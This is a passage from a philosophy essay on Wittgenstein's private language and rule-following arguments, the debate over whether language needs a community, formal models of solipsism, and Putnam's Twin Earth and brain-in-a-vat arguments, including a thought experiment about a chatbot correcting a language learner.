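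Wittgenstein's example is a signpost (§198). A walker who has learned to go by signposts turns left when the finger points left, usually without first choosing between this interpretation and the opposite one. He adds that her training only explains how she came to react as she does. For her to be *going by* the sign, there must also be a regular use of signposts, a custom. If she tries to justify what she does, her reasons will soon run out, and she will be inclined to say, "This is simply what I do" (§217). Jones can likewise show the sceptic how she carried the one, but eventually she has no further reason to give and just adds.

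Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, Colin McGinn and John McDowell all read §201 in roughly this way, although they disagree about much else. It is a persuasive reading of the text, but it is less clear whether it also answers Kripke's sceptic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, even if Jones doesn't interpret "plus", we can still ask what makes 125 the correct answer for her. McDowell would say that she was trained in the custom of adding. If the sceptic replies that the custom might equally be one of quadding, McDowell would say that it was a custom of adding all along, and would refuse to describe it as a mere pattern of noises and marks to which someone must then assign a meaning.

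On this view, the fact that Jones means plus cannot be built out of facts that don't mention meaning. Kripke considered this option and called it desperate. He found it mysterious that a finite state of mind could determine the correct answers to infinitely many sums. Crispin Wright replies that ordinary intentions have a similar reach. If I intend to prosecute anyone who trespasses on my land, my intention covers an unlimited number of people, though I have not thought of each of them, and nobody finds that mysterious. The example makes such states look familiar, but Wright recognises that we still need to explain how people know what they intend or mean without working it out from their own behaviour.

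David Lewis tried to break the tie by arguing that addition is the more natural thing to mean, because adding involves doing the same thing when the numbers get large and quadding does not. Boghossian doubts that one idea of naturalness could apply both to physical properties and to mathematical functions. None of these replies is generally accepted, but nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that if Jones is following a rule, there must be a difference between following it and merely thinking that she is (§202).

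### The diary

Wittgenstein then asks whether there could be a word for which this difference disappears (§243). He imagines a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate private sensations, which only the speaker can know, so nobody else could understand it. A diary in code would not be an example, because someone might break the code. Our ordinary words for sensations are not examples either, because other people can tell when we use them properly. When a child falls over and cries, adults teach him to say "ow" and later "it hurts", so that words take over from crying (§244). To get a private language, we have to remove the crying, the teaching and other people's checks, and leave only the sensation and a name for it.

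A man decides to keep a diary of a certain sensation (§258). On Monday he has the sensation and writes "S" in his calendar. He cannot put a definition of "S" into words, since other people might then understand it. Instead he concentrates on the sensation as he writes the sign, as if pointing to it inwardly. He supposes that this will make him remember the connection correctly in future. On Thursday he feels something and writes "S" again.

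The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on private language finds two possible answers in Wittgenstein's remarks to the question of what the diarist means by "S" on Thursday. One is that he means *this*, the sort of sensation he is having now. Then he cannot be wrong, but only because he has not said anything that could be right or wrong. If Thursday's sensation gives the sign its meaning, he cannot also check the sign against it. He is like the man in §279 who says, "But I know how tall I am!" and lays his hand on top of his head.

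The other answer is that "S" means the sort of sensation he named on Monday. This seems to allow for error, because Monday's sensation is over and he could be wrong about whether Thursday's is the same. But it assumes that on Monday he settled which sort he was naming. Thursday's sensation will resemble Monday's in some ways, but it may be sharper, briefer or in a different place, and concentrating hard on one sensation doesn't determine which differences matter. The teacher's pointing didn't determine this either when the builder's assistant learned "slab", but the assistant then went on to fetch stones, and others could accept them or send him back. The diarist has no such practice, only his impression on Thursday that this is S again. Wittgenstein writes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which only means that "here we can't talk about 'right'".

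There is nothing for the diarist to get right or wrong, so the problem isn't that he is likely to make mistakes. He has only gone through the motions of naming something. In the same way, my right hand can put money into my left hand, and my left hand can write a receipt, but no one has received a gift (§268).

Wittgenstein also imagines a use for the sign (§270). Suppose the diarist finds that whenever he writes "S", a manometer shows that his blood pressure has risen. He can now tell without an instrument that his blood pressure is rising. But it no longer matters whether he has identified the sensation correctly, because his predictions would be just as good if he got it wrong every time. "S" now has a meaning, but other people, such as his doctor, could learn it.

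### Is it an argument about memory?

For decades most commentators took the diary to be about the unreliability of memory. On their reading, the diarist cannot be sure on Thursday that he remembers Monday's sensation correctly, and he has no way of checking. Critics replied that users of a public language depend on memory just as much, so the argument would rule out all language. Defenders answered that other people can correct my memory of a public object but not my memory of a private sensation. The critics then either denied that a claim has to be correctable to be true, or looked for ways the diarist could check his entries.

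Anthony Kenny pointed out that the "connexion" the diarist has to remember is the meaning of "S", not which sensation to apply it to each time. Someone can know what "robin" means and still mistake a chaffinch for a robin. But on Kenny's account the diarist might still misremember what he meant by "S". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person can know something even if it was possible for them to be wrong about it, and that both readings assume the diarist gave "S" a meaning on Monday. If he did not, even a perfect memory would only tell him that he had concentrated and made a mark.

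This third reading makes the argument stronger, because the argument no longer depends on doubts that apply to everyone. It also fits Wittgenstein's question about what the inner ceremony is for, and his remark that an act of naming needs a good deal of preparation in the language to make sense (§257). But §265 gives the memory reading some support, because it sounds like a point about checking. There Wittgenstein discusses someone who tries to recall when a train leaves by picturing a page of the timetable. He asks how the picture could confirm anything if we couldn't test whether it was correct, and compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Supporters of the third reading reply that the train case involves a real timetable for the picture to match, whereas the diarist has not shown that there was ever a table of meanings for him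 to recall.

Kripke thinks Wittgenstein had already ruled out private language in §202, before the diary example, by way of the sceptical solution. On this reading, the diary only applies that result to sensations, where people are most inclined to resist it. Kripke's critics find it odd that Wittgenstein would then have spent so many remarks on the diary.

### The beetle in the box

The diarist deals with only one person's sensations. In §293 Wittgenstein imagines everyone learning the word "pain" from his own case alone. He compares this to each person having a box with something in it that they all call a "beetle". Each person can see inside his own box but no other, and claims to have learned from that alone what a beetle is. The boxes might all contain different things, the things might keep changing, and a box might even be empty. If these people still have a use for the word "beetle",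 they don't use it to name the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

The story shows only that if "pain" worked by naming a private object, that object would be irrelevant to what people say to each other about pain. Pain obviously is relevant when someone tells a dentist that it hurts, so the natural conclusion is that "pain" doesn't work that way. The word is tied from the start to injuries, cries and comfort. The story doesn't show that there are no inner experiences, or that they don't matter, though people sometimes read it that way. Wittgenstein says that the sensation is "not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either" (§304), meaning that it is not an object about which we can say nothing more.

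The beetle story also doesn't settle whether someone could understand "pain" without having felt it. A person with an empty box could use the word "beetle" perfectly well, but in the story that word doesn't name what is in the box, and it would be rash to assume that the same goes for "pain". Wittgenstein raises the question in §315 and asks how anyone could decide it, but doesn't answer it.

### What the argument rules out, and objections to it

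If the diary argument succeeds, it shows that no language could be intelligible only to its speaker. This counts against the solipsist for whom "pain" means "my pain", if he also holds that nobody else could even in principle understand the word. It does not show that a language must have several actual speakers, only that someone else could understand it. Wittgenstein allows that there could be people who spoke only in monologue, and says that an explorer who watched and listened to them might manage to translate what they said (§243). Showing that other people exist would take a further argument.

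A. J. Ayer, in *Can There Be a Private Language?* (1954), objected with the example of a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since infancy. Ayer thought this Crusoe might invent names for the birds on his island and, if so, could invent names for his sensations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that Crusoe could name the birds. They exist whatever he thinks of them, so he could call one by the wrong name, and a visitor could learn his words by watching him. The visitor could also learn a word for a sensation if Crusoe winced when he used it, or used it when he had cut his foot. Only a word with no such connections would be private, and Ayer's example doesn't show that Crusoe could have one.

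Ayer's other, deeper objection is that every check ends in somebody simply recognising something, so he sees no reason why the diarist can't simply recognise his sensation. If I check my memory of a train's departure time against the timetable, I still have to recognise the figures on the page. If I ask the stationmaster, I have to recognise his words. Wittgenstein agrees that justifications come to an end, and he says that using a word without a justification does not mean using it "without right" (§289). His defenders reply that what the figures on the page are doesn't depend on whether I recognise them, whereas nothing has yet determined what would count as recognising S.

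A defender of the diarist can answer that Monday's sensation also had a definite character, whatever the diarist thinks on Thursday. The two sensations are either alike or not, and insisting that someone must be able to find out assumes verificationism, the view that a claim is meaningless unless it can be tested. Some commentators have accused Wittgenstein of verificationism for this reason. The reply is that the two sensations are alike in some ways and not in others, and that "S" has no meaning until something determines which ways count.

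Lewis's idea might help the diarist if sensations fall into natural kinds. "S" would then name the most natural kind to which Monday's sensation belonged, just as "plus", on Lewis's view, means the more natural function. Thursday's entry could then be wrong even though nobody would ever know. But if the kind is natural in the way that kinds of bird are, a physiologist might one day discover it and learn to use "S", and so the language was never private. To keep the language private, the diarist needs kinds that are fixed independently of anything he thinks or does and that only he could ever detect. Wittgenstein would say that we have not given the idea of such a kind any meaning, but the diary example alone will not persuade someone who already believes in such kinds.

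## Whether using a language proves that other people exist

Even if nobody could have a word that only he could understand, there might still be only one person. Some philosophers think this is ruled out by a further argument for the social premise, that nobody can use a language unless other minds exist or have existed.

1. A language needs standards of correctness, so that a speaker can use a word wrongly as well as rightly.
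2. Only other people can supply those standards.
3. I use a language.
4. Therefore other people exist or have existed.

Jonathan Dancy sets out a version of the argument in his *Introduction to Contemporary Epistemology* (1985). The solipsist acknowledges no community, so he has no rule for deciding what to say about a new case. Whatever he says will be as correct as anything else, so his words lose their meaning. A. C. Grayling gives a shorter version in Prospect's *Grayling's question* (2007). He argues that nobody can follow a rule without some check on whether he is following it, and a solitary person can at best seem to himself to be checking. Thornton, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls solipsism incoherent rather than merely false, because nobody could even think it without other people.

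All three draw on Wittgenstein, but in the 1930s he treated solipsism as a confusion about expressions like "I" and "my pain", not as a hypothesis to disprove. Thornton points out that "Only I can have my blushes" is just as true as "Only I can have my pains", and it tells us only that we call a blush mine if I am the one blushing. The sentence about pain therefore doesn't show that we are cut off from one another, though it sounds as if it does. "I" is misleading too. A man who groans "I'm in pain" isn't reporting which member of a group is suffering, so he has not discovered a specially private owner of the pain. Wittgenstein said that his aim in philosophy was to show the fly the way out of the fly-bottle, and according to *The Refutation of Solipsism* (2022) the original fly was the solipsist. Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, quotes Barry Stroud's view that Wittgenstein's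 text contains no proofs about other minds at all, so the argument has to succeed without Wittgenstein's authority.

### Shared or merely shareable

Step 2 might be about actual people or about possible ones. *Private Language Problem* separates the two claims. The weaker claim is that a speaker's words must be ones that other people could understand in suitable circumstances. The stronger claim, called the community view, is that someone who has always lived alone cannot have a language, even if a visitor could understand the sounds he makes. The argument against solipsism needs the stronger claim, but the diary argument supports only the weaker one.

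Ayer and Rush Rhees disagreed about whether a solitary person could use a language in a 1954 symposium, which Munz credits with starting the debate. Ayer imagined a Crusoe who names the birds on his island. Rhees replied that such a man might make regular noises, but that these would not yet be words used according to a rule. The dispute has continued. *Language and the Society of Others* (1992) complains that the solitary language user is "again stalking the critical fields of Europe", after many thought Wittgenstein had refuted the idea.

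Norman Malcolm, who defended the community view, thought it made no more sense to say that someone who had always been alone spoke a language than to say that he bought and sold things. Baker and Hacker replied that what matters is whether someone else *could* master what the solitary person does. His behaviour might be rich enough to show that he had mastered a technique, even if he had never belonged to a community. Malcolm's comparison is poor because every sale needs a buyer and a seller, whereas people write shopping lists that only they will read.

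Both sides accept that a castaway who grew up in England can go on speaking English. Manninen, in *On the Impossibility of Solitary Persons*, quotes Hacker's remark that the castaway's words would not become gibberish if a catastrophe killed every other English speaker. Hacker also doubts that how someone acquired an ability matters to whether he has it now. If it doesn't matter, a lifelong solitary who did the same things as the castaway would have a language too. Manninen replies that creating something can take more than keeping it in existence. A statue needs a sculptor, but it can outlast the culture that produced it. This explains how the community view can allow for a last survivor, but it doesn't show that language is like a statue rather than like swimming, which someone might pick up alone.

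Those who think a solitary speaker is possible often cite §243, where Wittgenstein seems to allow for people who talk only in monologue. Hertzberg, in *Language: private, public, solitary, shared*, argues that the speaker there is Wittgenstein's imagined objector. The German reads that a person can give himself orders, and that we could *thus* imagine people who spoke only to themselves. The English translation leaves out "thus", which marks the second claim as an inference from the first. Elsewhere Wittgenstein ridicules this inference from what people sometimes do to what they might always do (§§344–345).

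Hertzberg also gives his own argument. He imagines a builder who stays behind after the others have left, muttering orders to himself as he carries the blocks. His mutterings count as orders because builders use those words to tell each other what to fetch. If nobody had ever used them that way, the sounds would have no function, since he would carry the same blocks in silence. On this account, the solitary speaker mainly lacks a listener, and the community's standards matter less.

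This is persuasive for orders, but less so for records. Hertzberg describes a woman who writes what looks like an account of a mushrooming trip, but who cannot explain any of her words or tell us whether the trip took place. We would hesitate to call it an account. But the creature that has always been alone on its island, and has marks for the plants there, could scratch a mark on a pot of roots that made it ill. When it sees the mark next winter, it leaves the pot shut. The mark has a use, and the creature's behaviour shows us what it is. The creature can also make a mistake, because if it marks the wrong pot it will be ill again. A defender of the community view may say that a few marks on pots are not a language. That is fair, but then he has to explain why the creature could never build a language by adding more marks and ways of combining them.

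Pole, in *The Notion of Logical Privacy*, looked for that explanation in Wittgenstein and did not find it. He found an argument that a language must refer to public things, such as "shoes, string or sealing wax", but none that it needs an actual community. Someone watching through a telescope from a flying saucer might notice regularities in a solitary speaker's behaviour and so learn his language. The language would be learnable in this way even if no one were in the saucer.

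A solitary speaker has only his own memory to rely on, so his checks are fewer than ours and probably worse, but they are the same kind of thing. Pole reports a dilemma that Jonathan Bennett raised about relying on memory. If my memory as a whole is suspect, checking it against what I now perceive doesn't help, because I need memory to make sense of what I perceive. The same must be true of hearing someone correct me, since I have to remember what her words mean. But if my memory as a whole is not suspect, one of my memories can support another. Pole adds that confirmation works only if each impression has some weight by itself, because any number of impressions with no weight would still have none together.

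### People, or things that behave like them

Nobody has proved the community view, then, but it might be true. Goldstein (2007) doesn't challenge it, but argues that it wouldn't refute the solipsist anyway. He considers a similar argument put to the baseball player Babe Ruth: a person who is always alone cannot play baseball, Ruth plays baseball, and so other people exist. If baseball requires team-mates with minds, Ruth can't be sure that he has ever played it until he is sure that the figures around him had minds. Or he may decide that he could play it with mindless automata or with projections of his own mind. Then he can be sure that he plays, but his playing doesn't show that other people exist. Goldstein notes that someone could say the same about language, and let automata or projections stand in for the people who are supposed to supply the criteria of correctness.

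The defender of the argument has a reply that Ruth lacks. I can doubt whether I have ever played baseball, but I can't coherently doubt whether I have a language, because I need one to formulate the doubt. So step 3 seems safe, but for a reason that weakens step 2. If I can know that I have a language merely by thinking in it, then "language" must cover whatever I am thinking in now, and we still have to find out whether that depends on anyone else. If "language" means something that requires at least two minds, then I can be certain only that I have something very like a language, which is enough to state solipsism.

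The defender can answer that this something also has right and wrong uses, and so also needs other people. But he then has to show that only people could provide the standards for right and wrong use. Suppose I point at a bird and say "robin", and an automaton says, "No, that's a wren." I can look again at the bird's tail and change my mind, just as I would if a person had corrected me.

Pole discusses a maxim of Bennett's that makes the same point more coldly, that "what people say is just a special case of what objects do". He thinks the maxim begs the question. The private language argument is supposed to show that a world of nothing but my own impressions makes no sense, even if it seems intelligible at first. A world in which other people are only a special sort of physical object may make no sense either, but Pole admits that Wittgenstein's argument about sensations does not show this,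 and he says he finds no other argument in Wittgenstein that does.

### What we must believe and what must be true

Peter Strawson tried to answer doubts about other minds without any claim about who corrects whom. According to Grayling's summary in Prospect, to doubt that other minds exist, I need the concept of another mind, so I must understand the difference between my mind and someone else's. I can do this only if there are criteria for telling one mind from another. On Strawson's account, these depend on there being persons, whose states of mind we identify by what goes on in their bodies. If I have such criteria, my doubt is empty, because I can express it only in a way of talking that already treats other minds as identifiable.

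Barry Stroud objected to arguments of this kind in "Transcendental Arguments" (1968). Even if nobody could think or speak without taking other people to exist, it would follow only that every speaker must *believe* that they exist, or at least that it must look to him as if they do. The belief could have the same role in his thinking if it were false. We could get from the belief to the existence of other people by adding the principle that a statement has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true. But anyone who accepts that principle can use it against the sceptic directly, without a special argument about language.

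The objection applies to the community argument too. I change "robin" to "wren" because I believe someone has corrected me. If I had dreamed that person, I would have made the same change for what seemed to me the same reason.

Some defenders settle for the weaker result. In *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985), Strawson no longer tried to refute the sceptic, and instead said that we cannot help believing in other people. This is awkward for an ontological solipsist, because his claim to be alone contradicts something he believes. It hardly troubles a sceptical solipsist, who can agree that he will always believe in other people and still say he doesn't know whether there are any.

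Others deny that there is a gap between people's behaviour and their minds. Thornton argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that we don't infer someone's anger from his red face and his shouting, because behaving in that way is part of being angry. The sceptic will say that such signs sometimes mislead us, so perhaps they always do. Wittgenstein answers that this doesn't follow, because some things that happen sometimes could not happen every time. People disobey some orders, but if nobody had ever obeyed one, there would be no such thing as an order. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a practice could consist entirely of failures, but the sceptic doesn't need to claim that. In his world people seem to obey orders, and he asks how we know that this is more than an appearance. Wittgenstein's reply doesn't settle that question, because a whole practice can be imagined without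 ever having existed, as when a novelist describes a currency that nobody has minted.

Pole replies more impatiently that someone who has a concept but refuses to apply it, even in the circumstances it is meant for, is hardly a doubter any more. He has withdrawn from the discussion, and, as Pole says, "silence is always unanswerable". This may be a reason to stop arguing with him, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

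### A solipsist who talks like everyone else

McCarty (2020), in *Solipsism for everyone*, uses formal logic to show how much a solipsist can say without contradicting herself. His solipsist speaks an ordinary public language and has a brother called John. When she speaks as a solipsist, she uses the same words but means something different by them. By "The horse runs" she means "It appears to me that the apparent horse runs". McCarty writes A φ for "it appears to me that φ", and φˢ for the ordinary sentence that translates her solipsistic sentence φ. These are his main clauses, partly in words:

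- (Rab)ˢ = A Rab, for a simple statement that a stands in the relation R to b
- (φ and ψ)ˢ = φˢ and ψˢ
- (not φ)ˢ = not φˢ
- (a = b)ˢ = for every property P, A Pa if and only if A Pb
- (for every x, φ)ˢ = for every x that exists for her, φˢ

So "John is tall" is true for her if it appears to her that John is tall, and "John is not tall" is true for her if it does not. Two things are the same for her if whatever appears to her true of one also appears true of the other. Something exists for her if it figures in how things appear to her and she takes it to be a thing in its own right, apart from any particular appearance. John exists for her in this sense. Macbeth's dagger does not exist for Macbeth, because although it appears to him that there is a dagger, he knows better than to conclude that some actual thing is appearing to him as a dagger.

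The words "and", "not" and "every" keep their usual logic, except that "every" covers only what exists for her. A valid inference in her solipsistic language therefore translates into a valid inference in her ordinary one. McCarty uses this to prove a soundness theorem, which states that if all the sentences in a set Γ are true for her and φ follows from Γ, then φ is true for her. So nobody can deduce something she must reject from premises she accepts as a solipsist. He also proves that her solipsism is consistent if her everyday beliefs, including those about how things appear, are consistent. Bertrand Russell claimed in 1912 that it is not logically absurd to suppose that the world consists only of oneself and one's experiences, and McCarty regards his theorems as a proof of this.

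This solipsist can accept all four steps of the community argument, including the conclusion that other people exist, provided she gives that conclusion her own meaning. It appears to her that John sometimes corrects her speech, so "John corrects my speech" is true for her.

But then it is not obvious that she is a solipsist, since McCarty himself says that his formulation doesn't imply that she is the only conscious subject. It does imply that how John appears to her settles the basic facts about him, which has some odd results. Suppose John tells her that he is thinking of a whole number from 1 to 10, and she believes him. It doesn't appear to her that he is thinking of 1, so "John is thinking of 1" is false for her. The same is true for every other number up to 10. So "John is thinking of 1, or 2, or 3, ... or 10" is also false for her, even though it appears to her that he is thinking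 of one of them.

McCarty proves that truth and appearance can differ in this way, using the example of two light bulbs that flash red by turns, so fast that she sees a single steady glow. It appears to her that something is red, but she can't say of either bulb that it appears red, so "Something is red" is not true for her. One advantage he finds is that she doesn't have to claim that every truth is apparent to her.

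The soundness theorem also supports solipsism less than it seems to, because it depends on almost nothing specific to appearances. As McCarty points out, it would still hold if A meant "it is known to me that" or "I am morally obliged, for my own sake, to bring it about that". It would also hold if A meant "the *Daily Telegraph* reports that". Someone who thought that the basic facts were whatever the *Daily Telegraph* reported would be equally safe from deductive refutation on his own premises, but that would not make his view much more plausible.

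A follower of Wittgenstein will also object that the model takes for granted what is in dispute. McCarty starts by giving the solipsist a meaningful public language, which she speaks in the town square, and then defines her solipsistic language by translating it into the public one. The community theorist wants to know how any of her words, including "appears", came to mean anything. McCarty answers a similar objection by comparing her language to non-Euclidean geometry. Mathematicians have shown that non-Euclidean geometry is consistent if Euclidean geometry is, by constructing models of it inside Euclidean geometry. But they can also develop it from its own axioms and ignore the models. Likewise, he says, the solipsist could begin with her solipsistic language and its rules of inference, and his own choice to begin with ordinary language is "an accident of exposition".

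This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that solipsism depends on the ordinary view for its consistency. It is a weak answer to the community theorist, because a geometer who starts from new axioms already has a language to write them in. A set of sentences can be consistent even if nobody could ever have meant anything by them. Still, the community theorist can't use this to refute the solipsist with a deduction she has to accept. He needs the premise that words get their meaning only from other people, and she can reject that premise or translate it into her own terms.

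Two of McCarty's other replies are weaker. He says it is plainly false that a language needs more than one speaker, because some Native American languages have only one living speaker. But the community view allows for a last speaker who learned from others. He also considers the objection that the solipsist's objects are individuated by how they appear to her, so if she has only finitely many appearances, she seems to have only finitely many numbers. He answers that 0 appears to her to be a number, and that whenever x does, x + 1 does too. But he argues elsewhere that a logical truth containing as many symbols as the universe has atoms would never appear to anyone, and the same seems true of a number with that many digits.

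McCarty concludes that a successful refutation of solipsism would have to be non-deductive. Schwitzgebel and Moore attempt one in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*. The experimenter judges whether four-digit numbers are prime, and does worse than what seems to be an Excel program. He also tries to remember arbitrary combinations of numbers and letters, and does worse than what seems to be a collaborator with hidden notes. The natural explanation is that something outside his mind got the answers right. A determined solipsist can say that some hidden part of his mind is better at arithmetic than he is, but he has no independent reason to believe this. If the experiment with prime numbers works, it shows only that something exists outside the experimenter's mind, which could be a computer program rather than another person.

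### A speaker whom only a chatbot corrects

Perhaps a chatbot can correct my language as a spreadsheet can correct my arithmetic. Suppose a woman alone at a weather station is learning Portuguese from a chatbot, and nobody else corrects her. She writes that her soup was "esquisita", intending to call it exquisite, and the chatbot tells her that the word means "odd". The correction is right whether or not the chatbot understands anything, because Portuguese speakers use the word to mean "odd". If the chatbot had told her that it meant "delicious", it would have been wrong for the same reason. Like a dictionary, the chatbot reports a standard that Portuguese speakers set.

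This standard comes from the minds of people who speak Portuguese. But she could not use her lessons to prove to a solipsist that these people and their minds exist, since he would say that the lessons might have gone exactly the same way if they had never existed.

To find out whether he could be right, we can imagine a girl who has grown up with no other people, only a talking machine. The machine's program arose by accident, so its history includes no speakers either. When she was small, it made sounds when she pointed at things and objected when her sounds didn't match. Now she is ten and talks to it all day about the pots, the weather and the leaking roof. If she calls a cracked pot "whole", has she used the word wrongly?

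The girl and the machine can agree, recognise each other's mistakes and rely on each other's reports about the roof, which is what Kripke's sceptical solution requires of speakers. If correctness requires nothing more, it doesn't require a second mind.

Claudine Verheggen, whose defence of the community view Manninen sets out, would require more. She holds that having a language requires grasping, at least dimly, that there is an objective standard for one's words, and that genuine disagreement takes two parties. Someone who deals only with a creature that has no language is no better off than someone entirely alone, because he "has the last and only say on everything". This is plausible if the creature is a dog, which can't correct my use of a word. But the girl hears from the machine that the pot is cracked, and when she fills it she finds that this is true. Verheggen could reply that the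 machine only seems to disagree, because it doesn't grasp that there is anything to be right about. If so, the girl can't tell whether she has a language until she knows whether the machine has that grasp, so she would need to know that there was another mind before she could use step 3 to prove it.

Some uses of words do seem to need another mind. Hertzberg imagines telling his wife that he will meet her "at the bank" at five. She goes to the Midland Bank, and he goes to the riverbank. The rules of English don't settle which of them made the mistake. They have to argue about where they usually meet and what business they had that day, and so about what each was entitled to expect of the other. The girl and the machine could have a similar misunderstanding about which shed she meant. But if the machine leaves her standing in the rain, it is not clear that it has let her down the way a husband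 would have. When we say we are entitled to expect the right time from a clock, we mean only that the clock is usually right. So the standards for promises and arrangements may depend on what people owe each other, while the standard for "cracked" doesn't seem to.

The machine can't be the standard for "cracked" either. Suppose its usage drifts and it begins to accept "pot" for lids. If whatever it accepts is right, it can't make a mistake, and it is in the same position as the diarist with his "S". A community that is right by definition has the same problem. Pihlström, in *Two kinds of methodological solipsism*, makes the related complaint that philosophy in the later Wittgenstein's manner replaces the solipsist's "I" with "we" and remains solipsistic in its method. The girl has a better answer. She pours water onto a lid, it runs off, and she tells the machine that the lid is no use as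 a pot. She can object because they have both been using "pot" for things that hold water, and whether a thing holds water doesn't depend on what either of them says.

The lone creature on its island has that kind of check too, but nobody points out the mistakes it misses. The machine points out the girl's missed mistakes, and it might do so better than most people would. A community theorist who thinks she still has no standard of correctness must say what a mind would add to the machine's corrections. She could look for any addition that she could notice. But if a mind would add nothing she could ever notice, then no amount of correction, however good, could show her that anyone else was there.

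## What a speaker must be connected to in order to refer

The girl and her talking machine could correct each other about pots because they both dealt with pots. Reference is the relation between a word and the thing or kind it stands for. Externalists hold that what a speaker's words mean, and so what they refer to, depends partly on her surroundings, history or community. If externalists are right, someone who wonders whether anything exists outside her own mind may need outside things in order to mean anything by the question.

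### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam made the best-known case for externalism in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, which is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a different chemical, which he calls XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst as well. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth both asked for "water", with the same thirst and the same picture in mind. Putnam thinks the man on Earth was nevertheless referring to H₂O and his double to XYZ, so the man on Earth would have been mistaken if he had called a glass of XYZ "water".

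So two people can be alike on the inside and still refer to different things. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the doubles could not be exactly alike, but a metal that neither of them contains would serve just as well.)

One could object that in 1750 "water" covered any liquid that behaved like water. Some words do work that way, such as "jade", which covers two different minerals. When people learned this, nobody concluded that one of them had never been jade. Putnam has to assume that people used "water" for whatever was the same stuff as their samples. Donald Davidson, another externalist, says in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001) that he distrusts thought experiments about conditions that never arise. He prefers to start from how people learn words. A child learns "cow" from people who say it when cows are present, and Davidson thinks that what regularly prompts such early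 words also determines what they refer to.

The connection need not be direct. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference.

### The brain in the vat

Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with an ant that crawls across sand and happens to trace a line resembling Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and Putnam says it has not drawn him. The ant would not have named him by tracing the letters of his name either. A mark can stand for a man only if something connects it to him, and Putnam uses this point against the sceptic.

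The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* describes a world that contains only brains, a vat, and a laboratory of supercomputers that stimulate the brains. The arrangement came about at random, and the brains have always been in it. They seem to themselves to have bodies, walk among trees and talk to their friends. Putnam argues that I am not one of these brains.

1. A word refers to things of some kind only if its user has a suitable causal connection with things of that kind.
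2. A brain that has always been in the vat has no such connection between its word "vat" and vats.
3. So its word "vat" does not refer to vats. At most it refers to whatever regularly prompts the word, such as a vat in the simulated scenery.
4. So when the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is at most thinking that it is a brain in a simulated vat. That is false, because in the simulation it has a body and is walking about.
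5. If I am not such a brain, "I am a brain in a vat" is also false when I think it, for the ordinary reason.
6. So "I am a brain in a vat" is false whichever of us thinks it.

The brain could not think "vat" without the vat that keeps it alive, which may seem to make step 2 wrong. Putnam answers that the same is true of all the brain's other words, such as "tree" and "Tuesday", so this dependence gives the word "vat" no special connection to vats.

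The argument does not apply to someone whom scientists kidnapped last night and made into a brain in a vat. She learned the word "vat" from real vats, so if she now thinks "I am a brain in a vat", she is right. Schönbaumsfeld (2023), in *Scepticism About Scepticism or the Very Idea of a Global 'Vat-Language'*, argues that such cases do not threaten our knowledge in general. Many of the woman's beliefs are still true, such as that London is the capital of England and that cats are mammals. The story also presupposes a world with vats and scientists, which she used to perceive correctly. Schönbaumsfeld adds that being able to imagine the kidnapping is no evidence that it happened, and that present science could not carry it out. This reply is fair if the kidnapping is supposed to have happened last night, but less convincing if it happened ten years ago, because everything the woman has since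 read about the state of science would have come from the computer.

The longer she stays in the vat, the less clear it is what her words refer to. Davidson thinks such a brain could not be radically deceived for long, because its thoughts would come to be about whatever was systematically causing them. On that view, her word "tree" would gradually stop referring to trees, and Putnam's argument would begin to apply to her.

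In *Language in Dreams*, Meissner similarly distinguishes someone who has always been dreaming from someone who once had contact with real things, or who wakes up every morning. Meissner concludes that a sceptic who supposes she once had such contact can still wonder meaningfully whether she is dreaming. So the argument does not resolve some ordinary sceptical worries, but none of them is a reason for solipsism, because the kidnapped woman has met other people, and so have most dreamers.

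### Which language am I speaking?

Suppose I accept Putnam's six steps. I can then say "I am not a brain in a vat" and know that my sentence is true, whether I am speaking English or the language of the brains in vats. But in their language, the sentence is true because the speaker is not a brain in a *simulated* vat, even though the speaker is a brain in a real one. To infer from the truth of my sentence that I am not a brain in a real vat, I seem to need to know already which language I am speaking, and that depends on whether I am in a vat.

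A defender of Putnam can say that I don't need to investigate what my own words mean. "Vat", as I use it, refers to vats. Davidson makes a similar point about thoughts. When someone asks me what I think, I can answer only in my own sentences, so the answer is usually obvious, just as it is obvious that my sentence "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

But a brain in the vat could say all this too, and be just as right. Similarly, a hiker lost in fog can be certain that the sentence "I am here" is true without knowing where she is. Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that the argument only makes the sceptic change his words. Instead of saying that he may be a brain in a vat, he can say that he may lack the concepts needed to think the truth about his situation, which is hardly less worrying.

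Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, discusses the common complaint that if Putnam were right, we would not know what our own words mean. Ludwig denies that a causal theory of reference has this consequence by itself, but thinks Putnam's way of arguing for the theory commits him to it.

### How little this says about other people

Even if Putnam's argument shows that I am not a brain in a vat, it doesn't show that anyone else exists. I could have encountered real vats and trees, and learned the words for them from an automaton that pointed at them, without there being any other minds. Being in a vat wouldn't rule out other minds either. In Putnam's own version of the story, everyone is in the vat together, and the computer relays what each brain tries to say to the others. When I seem to talk to a friend, I really am talking to her, although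 neither of us has a mouth.

The same argument does not seem to work with the word "mind". To think "There are no other minds", I need a word that refers to minds, so I must have had contact with at least one, but contact with my own seems to be enough.

An ontological solipsist believes in neither brains nor vats, so she doesn't claim to be a brain in a vat. If she is right, an externalist should say that her word "tree" refers to something in her own mind, and that much of what she says about trees is true. McCarty counts the Twin Earth argument among those that fail against his solipsist, who can also say truly that there are trees, meaning something about how things appear to her.

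### Davidson's triangle

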